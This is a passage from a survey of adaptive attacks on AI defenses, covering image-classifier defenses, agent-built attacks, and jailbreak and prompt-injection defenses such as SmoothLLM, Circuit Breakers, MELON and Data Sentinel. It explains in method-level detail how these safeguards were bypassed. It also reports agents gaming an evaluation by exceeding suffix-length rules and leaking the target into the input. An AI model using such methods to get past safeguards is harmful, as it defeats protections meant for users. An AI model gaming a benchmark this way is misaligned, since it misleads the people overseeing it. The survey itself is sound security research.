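Here a(x) is the picture that attack a makes from x, and c is 1 if the defense classifies that picture correctly and 0 if not. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a k-Winners-Take-All network. Separately, the attacks left 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% accuracy, but the network classified only 18.5% of the pictures correctly under all four. Carlini and colleagues concede that the gap between the best single attack and the combined result is often smaller than this. With a randomized defense, the tester should first average each attack's result over fresh runs.

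The guide also includes a long checklist, with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not satisfy all of them, and a useless defense could satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defenses from leading conferences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check the quality of these tests, they chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and circumvented all of them. They describe all thirteen as having undergone adaptive testing, but according to their own case studies, three of the papers contained no such analysis. The other ten defenses had been tested with adaptive attacks, but their designers had failed to find the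 weaknesses.

In most cases the attacks showed that the defense added no robustness to the underlying network, though they did not always reduce accuracy to 0%. The attacks needed no new techniques, so the designers could have run them. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

### A detector that adds noise

One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd* by Kevin Roth and colleagues, tries to detect adversarial pictures and reject them. It assumes that noise disturbs the network's answer more on an adversarial picture than on an ordinary one. Let y be the label the network predicts and i any other label. The lead of y over i is the difference between their logits:

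g_i(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x)

The detector measures how much of this lead disappears, on average, when it adds random noise δ:

drop = g_i(x) − E[ g_i(x + δ) ]

If the drop exceeds a threshold for any label i, the detector rejects the picture. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two terms separately and asked how standard attacks affect each. These invented numbers show the pattern they described:

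| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| From PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −8 | 8.1 |

PGD keeps raising the wrong label's lead until it is abnormally large. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the correct label. The detector catches the images that both attacks produce, but an adversarial image need not be of either kind. Roth and colleagues had also combined PGD with EOT. This made the wrong label hold up better under noise, but the attack still pushed its lead on the noise-free image far too high.

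This suggested a simpler goal. If an adversarial picture had the same logits as an ordinary picture of another class, its lead would be ordinary too. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary picture x_t from another class and had PGD minimize

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

where x′ is the attacked picture. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A more expensive version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When they averaged this new loss over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary pictures. Averaging over the randomness had not been enough while the attack was maximizing the wrong quantity.

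### A detector for each class

Xuwang Yin and colleagues proposed another defense. They seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, and Tramèr's group at first expected the defense to withstand attack. In this defense, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and a separate detector for that label then checks the picture. If the detector's score is too low, the system rejects the picture. Yin's group used adversarial training to teach each detector to give low scores to altered pictures of other classes.

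Yin and colleagues wrote an attack against the whole system. It first made the classifier give a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the true label's. Suppose the picture shows a cat, the classifier now labels it "dog", and a detector score above 0 passes. The dog detector gives −3 and the ship detector −1, so the attack raises the ship detector's score to 2. The loss has improved by 3, but the system still rejects the picture because it checks only the dog detector.

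Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss function inconsistent when a higher loss does not mean that the attack is closer to success. Even an attack that finds the highest possible loss could fail. This problem differs from gradient masking because the gradients can be accurate but computed from the wrong function.

The replacement attack splits the task into nine simpler ones. For each wrong label t, it changes the image until the classifier assigns t by a small margin, then raises only the score of the detector for t. It takes 100 PGD steps per label and keeps the best of the nine results. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary images, the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense uses the highest-scoring detector's label as its final label. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

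The testers doubted that a better attack would lower these figures much further, because the defense was simple and using twice as many steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Their judgment is reasonable, though both figures remain upper bounds.

### Why designers' own attacks fall short

Designers who have spent months on a defense hope that attacks on it will fail, so when one does, they have little reason to look for a mistake in the attack. Yet Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them.

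Outsiders who test a defense have the opposite incentive from its designers, because a failed attack gives them little to publish. They keep working on the attack, but they may overlook a bug that helps them, as the re-testers of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense did at first. Both sides therefore need to check the work, but Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-testing old defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

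The simplest failure is stopping the attack too early. Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained several networks to disagree in their wrong answers, then tested the combination with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. A color value starting at its original level could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.01, starting from the designers' code and changing one thing at a time.

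| Attack, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from heavily distorted pictures | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

Pang and colleagues used many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical, so a defense that stopped one was likely to stop the others.

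Designers also reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own defense, or they average at the wrong point in the attack. Mixup Inference, for example, blends each image with several others before classifying it. Its designers ran several attacks that each failed, averaged the resulting changes to the image, and reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defense.

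Complicated attacks are harder to debug. The designers of another detector tested it with an attack that added four losses together, and the largest probably outweighed the rest. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the network confidently misclassified, then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

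### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the designer's skill or effort. Their paper introducing AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could evaluate their defenses poorly. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network.

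Each of the two PGD attacks starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This lets it explore the permitted region with large steps before refining its best result with smaller ones.

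One of these two attacks uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

Here y is the correct label, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 200 and the next two have 0 and −10, the value is −200/210, or about −0.95. Dividing every logit by 100 leaves the value unchanged, so the large logits that defeated attacks on defensive distillation have no effect on this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. On one network, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the ratio attack.

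FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defenses. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with an attack that took far more computation.

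A low score on a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack refutes a claim of robustness, and nobody can blame it on settings chosen to suit the attacker. Running the same suite on every network also makes leaderboards possible. A high score establishes much less, and Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It left the k-Winners-Take-All network with adversarial training at 18.5% accuracy, while a hand-designed attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that blocks it. Designers may do this by accident if they keep whichever version of a defense scores best on AutoAttack.

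AutoAttack has to be modified for random defenses. Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 random draws (EOT) and left out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make them fail. For all nine random networks they tested, robust accuracy under the modified suite was lower than in the original paper, by more than 10 points for seven of them. Yet AutoAttack with EOT later barely lowered the accuracy of the random defense that Sitawarin and colleagues broke with their own attack, so a score below the designers' figure may still be well above the true one.

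### Defenses that optimize at test time

Some defenses run a new optimization for each image, either to clean it or to adjust the network. RobustBench excludes these defenses because standard attacks do not suit them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed separate attacks for nine of them. The table shows five of the nine defenses on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

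| What the defense does at test time | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Same network without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Adds noise, then adjusts the picture | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Combines the picture with stored images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Cleans the picture using an auxiliary network | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
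| Cleans the picture with an energy-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

Four of the nine defenses made an already robust network slightly worse. If the figure holds, the gain from 0% to 33.7% in the last row is real progress over an undefended network, but adversarial training does better and runs in a fraction of the time.

The evaluation of SODEF shows how a good attack suite can give misleading results when it is used to transfer attacks from one network to another. SODEF's designers ran AutoAttack on the network without the differential equation, then tested the full defense on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, and the underlying network was already robust, so most of the test images were unmodified. AutoAttack also does not strengthen a change once it has fooled the first network, and a change that barely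 succeeds there may well fail on another network.

Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with an attack that raised the loss as much as it could on every image. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on the images from AutoAttack and 52.2% on the new ones. Lee and Kim later attacked the whole defense and lowered its accuracy further, so 52.2% was only an upper bound on SODEF's robust accuracy.

### AI agents as attackers

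Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and that no tool, however sophisticated, could test a defense comprehensively. The best tools then were fixed suites like AutoAttack. An AI agent can now read the paper describing a defense, examine the code, write an attack and revise it based on the result.

Two of the same researchers helped build a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which gives agents the paper and code for each defense and asks for images that fool it. A program can check success by running the defense on those images. According to the preprint (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable defenses with public code, but could get the code for only 46 papers to run. Those papers yielded 51 implementations. Another 24 came from a Google course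 whose teachers had rewritten published defenses to be as clear as possible.

| Attacker | Textbook defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The textbook versions come from real published defenses, so the difficulty of working with messy research code probably explains much of the gap. Opus 4 was barely better than the older Sonnet on the textbook defenses but broke more than twice as many real ones.

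Successful attacks on some of the defenses had already been published, and the models might have memorized them. But in the preprint's tests, giving an agent the paper that described the attack hardly helped. Gradient-free search may also break some defenses without any insight into how they work. The benchmark's designers caution that they simplified some implementations, so breaking one of those does not prove that the original defense fails.

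These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later agents have gone further on a related task. *Claudini* (2026) asked agents to invent attack algorithms against language models. The algorithms search for a suffix, a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model produce a chosen output when the attacker adds it to a prompt. They minimize

L(x) = −Σ_i log p( t_i | prompt, x, t_1 … t_(i−1) )

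Here x is the suffix, t_1, t_2 and so on are the tokens of the chosen output, and p is the probability the model gives each one. Tokens are discrete, so PGD can't take small steps. The usual algorithms instead use gradients to suggest replacement tokens, then test them.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received more than 30 published attack algorithms and their scores. It repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget, and used the result to plan the next. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent developed its algorithms for this target on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best algorithm got past the screen 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published one.

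In a second experiment, the agent developed an attack algorithm by forcing three unrelated models to produce random tokens. The algorithm then achieved a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The best published algorithm reached 82%, even after an automatic search for its best settings. Another agent, running Kimi K2.6, also produced an algorithm that reached 100%.

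The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. In the random-token task, Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the library of published algorithms, but only to 2.12 without it. The agents also needed supervision. After running out of real improvements, one agent made its suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. Another, running GPT-5.5, put the random target into the input, which lowered the loss without producing a better algorithm. Tests on new targets exposed some of these tricks.

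*Claudini* proposes that a new defense should at least survive this kind of automated search. The results support that, but they only partly answer the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. People had chosen the loss, and the agents looked for better ways to minimize it. For the two detectors above, the hard part was finding a loss that matched the defense. *AutoAdvExBench* tests that step, and the 2025 agents failed on most real defenses. Still, a 37% success rate is too high for the 2020 claim to hold without qualification, and stronger models have appeared since.

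### Uneven use of the standard in 2026

Designers now apply adaptive testing to agents that read web pages and use tools, where the main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates the attack by rewriting the planted instructions for each defense, using only the system's responses as feedback. In tests of ten defenses on five models, the paper found that benchmarks with fixed attacks often overestimate how well a defense works.

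*APEX* (2026), which presents a later defense, tested AutoDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the original attacks, so it left AutoDojo out of its reported results. Under the worst-result rule, even a few extra successes should count. This result also suggests that an automated attacker can be strong in one setting and weak in another, so testers may still have to adapt the tool.

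Computing budgets for adaptive attacks vary widely between papers. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what agents may do, gave its attacker a description of the defense and up to 200 runs of the agent per task. It tested rival defenses only with the benchmark's ready-made attacks, and acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable they are. Unusually, this bias favors the rivals. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refined its attacks separately for every defense, but for at most 10 rounds.

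Low success rates are hard to interpret when the attacker has made so few attempts. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested three models with attacks written by hand for each scenario. Compared with a standard template, these attacks raised the success rate from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models may be hard to attack, or the attacks may be poor. *AgentDyn* leans toward the second explanation and says that attacks are developing more slowly than defenses. In 2025, a team that combined gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers got past twelve published defenses of language models.

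## Defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as give instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while it works for someone else. Jailbreaks mostly produce harmful text, but an injection can make an agent delete files or send a user's private data to a stranger.

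Researchers measure both jailbreaks and prompt injection with the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved. A measured rate is a lower bound on the true one, because a better attack might raise it. Attackers also have more freedom than they do with images, since someone who wants a harmful answer can usually rewrite the whole request. Even so, many papers on language model defenses have reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attribute these low rates to weak testing, which they consider worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

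### Why searches over text fail so easily

PGD can't take small steps through text, because an attacker can only replace one token with another. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and the gradient gives the effect of small changes to those numbers. Replacing a token moves them a long way, often to a point where the gradient is different. The defense caused a similar problem in the k-Winners-Take-All networks, but in text the problem exists even without a defense.

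Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known algorithm that uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens. At each step it tries 512 altered suffixes and keeps the best. A standard run optimizes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, which takes 256,000 queries. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 such suffixes. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, so a failed GCG run is weak evidence that a model is robust.

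GCG also usually optimizes the wrong objective. It raises the probability that the response opens with a set phrase agreeing to the request, but a model can produce that phrase and then write something harmless. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attack made the agreeing phrase more than 60% likely on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, but the answer that followed was harmless. The paper calls this objective inconsistent, a term it takes from Tramèr and colleagues.

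Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the average harmfulness of everything the model might answer. If R(y) is a harmfulness score that a second language model gives to response y, and P(y | x) is the probability of that response to prompt x, the gradient of the average is

∇ₓ E[ R(y) ] = E[ R(y) · ∇ₓ log P(y | x) ]

The attacker samples a few responses, scores them for harmfulness, and makes the harmful ones more likely. To reduce noise, the attack subtracts the average of the other scores from each score. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their weights become 0.87, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.33, so the attack tries to make the first response more likely and the other three less likely. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 roughly doubled when it used this objective with its original search algorithm.

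### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM is the closest relative of the randomized image defenses. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG's suffixes are brittle. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters was often enough to cut its success rate below 1%. Their defense makes N copies of the prompt, changes a percentage q of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then takes a vote:

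jailbreak = yes if (1/N) · Σ_j J( M(Q_j) ) > 1/2

Q_j is the j-th altered copy, M is the model, and J is 1 if the response complies with a harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. The user receives one of the responses that agree with the majority. In the original tests, the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama-2, two open models from 2023. When the defense used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%.

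Robey and colleagues also calculated how often the defense should succeed. If each altered copy of a prompt is harmless 80% of the time, a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. But if an attacker finds a prompt for which only 20% of the copies are harmless, the vote stops it only 3% of the time. The calculation assumes that an attack fails once some small number of its characters change. Unlike the certificate for randomized smoothing, the guarantee therefore covers only attacks with this weakness.

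Robey and colleagues recognized that their defense, SmoothLLM, needed an adaptive test. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in the prompt, and GCG can't compute gradients through those changes. They therefore ran GCG on a differentiable stand-in that perturbs tokens instead of characters, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model. Robey and colleagues counted this as resistance to adaptive attacks, but attacks run entirely on a stand-in can be weak, as they were against thermometer encoding.

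*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a better adaptive attack that needs no gradient. The attack puts invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real request, along with formatting markers from the target model's own conversations. A random search swaps examples in and out, and keeps a swap if it makes the start of a harmful answer more likely. Against SmoothLLM, the search applies the idea behind EOT by scoring each combination of examples on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. With eight examples, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against Llama-2 behind SmoothLLM, for all three of the defense's ways of changing characters.

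Fluent attacks get past SmoothLLM without being adapted to it. The success rate of *PAPILLON* (2024), an automated method for mutating jailbreak prompts, fell only slightly against SmoothLLM, and *CCJA* (2025) reports that the defense stops GCG but struggles with coherent text. A likely reason is that a language model, like a human reader, can still understand a clear sentence with a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), a follow-up that all four of SmoothLLM's designers worked on, reports that character changes protect only moderately against such attacks and replaces them with changes that preserve meaning.

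*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds on SmoothLLM and repeats its mistake about gradients. The defense garbles the prompt, restores it to normal text by paraphrasing or spell-checking, and then takes a vote, as SmoothLLM does. This is close to what DiffPure does to images. Lin and colleagues write that attacks like GCG cannot adapt to a defense without gradients, so the only adaptive attack they tested was PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. Adaptive PAIR succeeded against Llama-2 2% of the time behind their defense and 8% behind SmoothLLM. But it succeeded only 12% of the time with no defense, so it was a weak attack on this model even without one. Zheng and colleagues had already passed 80% against the same model behind SmoothLLM.

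"Guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. With ten rewritten copies, the theorem gives a 95% chance of stopping an attack if each copy is harmless at least 89% of the time. That rate depends on the attack, and the theorem puts no limit on how effective the attack can be.

The new defense seems more useful than SmoothLLM. On a test of following ordinary instructions, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defense, 19.8% with SmoothLLM and 36.7% with the new defense.

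### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make harmful answers impossible to complete, whatever prompt had started them. They retrained a model to minimize

c₁ · max( 0, cos( h₀(s), h(s) ) ) + c₂ · ‖ h₀(r) − h(r) ‖

Here s is a harmful text and r is an ordinary one. The original model's internal state while it processes a text is h₀, and the retrained model's is h. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term makes the internal state on harmful text unrelated to the original, while the second keeps the state on ordinary text unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights. If an attacker gets the retrained model to begin a harmful answer, the answer should become incoherent.

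In the original tests on Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. The model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Even an attack that set the embeddings directly, with no limit and no need to match real words, succeeded only 9.6% of the time.

One of the 2018 warning signs is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the original attack was weak and changed three things. They took steps along the signs of the gradient, as PGD does, because the original step rule was very sensitive to its settings. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. They also collected 20 responses per request during the attack and counted the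 attack as successful if any response was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New step rule and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| 20 responses checked as well | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes improved the search without extra computation. The third also gave the attacker more chances, so the last row overstates how much the optimization improved. Zou and colleagues had published their code and models, and they helped with the re-test. Both teams call this attacker unrealistically strong for a closed model, whose users can send only text. The result showed that the original test was faulty, but not whether text attacks would work.

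Early attacks on Circuit Breakers mostly failed. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates adversarial suffixes, trained on suffixes optimized against an undefended Llama-2. With 200 tries per request, these suffixes broke a Circuit Breakers version of Llama-2 on 10 of 520 requests. This was weak evidence of robustness because the suffixes were made without knowledge of the defense. Geisler and colleagues then attacked the Llama 3 version directly with GCG. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when it optimized for the usual goal, an agreeing phrase, and 50% of the time when it optimized for the average harmfulness of the responses. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with reinforcement learning.

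The early text results therefore largely reflected weak optimization of the attacks. The choice of loss probably mattered especially for this defense, because Circuit Breakers acts after a harmful answer has begun, while the usual loss measures only the opening words. These tests used different models and lists of requests, and attackers may still need more effort to get past the defense. But a 100% attack success rate largely undermines the claim that it holds against attacks its designers had not seen.

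### Testing with a list of known attacks

Many evaluations run a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models and count how many still work, instead of searching for new attacks. Some defenses are trained on similar prompts, so a low count may mean only that the defense recognizes them.

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, tests whether planted text can redirect an agent doing office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. Its standard attack is a single template, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in tests by Nasr and colleagues, even with no defense. A search for better attacks succeeded in 75% of cases. Any defense added to this model, even one that did nothing, would therefore show a 0% attack success rate on the template.

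Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a review of 116 attacks and 63 defenses. Newer models refuse many harmful requests without an added defense, so evaluators should judge a defense by how much it improves on the model's own training and what drawbacks it has. A model that refuses plainly harmful requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

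### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses that use four broad methods:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimized against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks or harmful text.
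- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that an injection should disturb.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense. Every attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the best attempts to make new ones. The researchers used GCG, the gradient attack, only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed a text, saw the response and its score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions per case, and training then made its successful choices more likely.

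The search attacker kept a pool of candidate texts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on a selection of them, eight at a time. Another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not show progress. The search could use up to 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. More than 500 human attackers took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where shorter attacks earned more points.

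Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG, a gradient attack, succeeded 96% of the time, so gradient attacks on text sometimes work. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, mostly by using text that posed as system-level instructions. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured a 5% rate on 80 cases they selected, then raised it to 96% with their search.

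The remaining AgentDojo defenses can run with any model. The table shows attack success rates with two models, and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
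| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks when PIGuard was in place. A filter can always stop more attacks by flagging more text. However, Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks, so flagging more text does not fully explain PIGuard's resistance. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if someone tuned the filter to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

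Nasr and colleagues state that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. On Gemini, however, MELON and PIGuard were the only two defenses at 0% under the fixed attack, and the search broke them least often. Their conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness fits the Gemini results better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Spotlighting may have given real protection, or the search may have stopped too early. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

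MELON relies on a secret check. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to planted instructions and raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this defense. When given the description, it found instructions that apply during the user's task but not during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

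Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text along with a secret key to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. The successful attacks let the detector repeat the key but redefined the user's task, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message instead classified it as spam or not spam. It did so with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

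### People against automated search

The human attackers beat every challenge in the competition without being told which defense they faced. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both the search and the human attackers tried, the search succeeded on 69% and the humans on all of them.

This comparison overstates how well individual people do. A combination counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search might have closed much of the gap, but the single run still missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

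The competition also shows how much an overall verdict on a defense can leave out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON failed, but attackers needed many more tries to break it. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants varied widely in skill and effort, so Spotlighting probably didn't make the model weaker.

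Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to attack it. They still see some use for filters, because filters are easy to add and they stop careless attackers.

### Gradient attacks on agents

Gradient-based attacks can be enough to break a defense when the attacker has the model's weights and a well-defined target. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. In each test case, an agent read planted text that asked it to use a harmful tool. The attacker therefore needed the agent to produce a short, fixed command rather than a long harmful answer, and the start of that command is a better target than a phrase of agreement.

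They adapted the attack to each kind of defense. Against a detector, they added a second loss and searched for a string that minimized

a · L_agent + (1 − a) · L_detector

where the first loss is low when the agent uses the harmful tool, the second is low when the detector finds nothing, and a sets the balance. Protect AI's detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the new ones aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama. To beat a filter that rejects gibberish, they switched to an algorithm that builds readable strings one token at a time.

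Paraphrasing defenses reword the input, which should destroy an optimized attack string. Zhan and colleagues first found a string that worked on the agent, then found a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first. A similar method might work against the rewriting step that Lin, Niu and colleagues added to SmoothLLM, but the attack would also have to survive SmoothLLM's random changes and vote.

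The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half the cases against every defense. The original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent, so that agent had looked safe mainly because the attacks were weak. The study used 100 test cases and two models that were small even then, gave the attacker full access, and didn't measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary tasks.

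### Filtering what leaves the system

All of these defenses rely on a neural network to resist or recognize the attack. Rules enforced by ordinary program code, by contrast, can't be overridden by persuasion. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including a password-like token, in Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, building on whichever had extracted the most.

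Every defense that depended on the model broke within 300 rounds. An instruction never to reveal credentials lasted 49 rounds. Security rules at both ends of the prompt looked nearly perfect after 25 rounds but broke after 277. A filter on incoming messages, part code and part language model, failed first, after 39 rounds, because people can phrase a request in endless ways.

The defense that withstood the attacks was a few lines of code that compare each response with the hidden instructions and block it if any of the text matches. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

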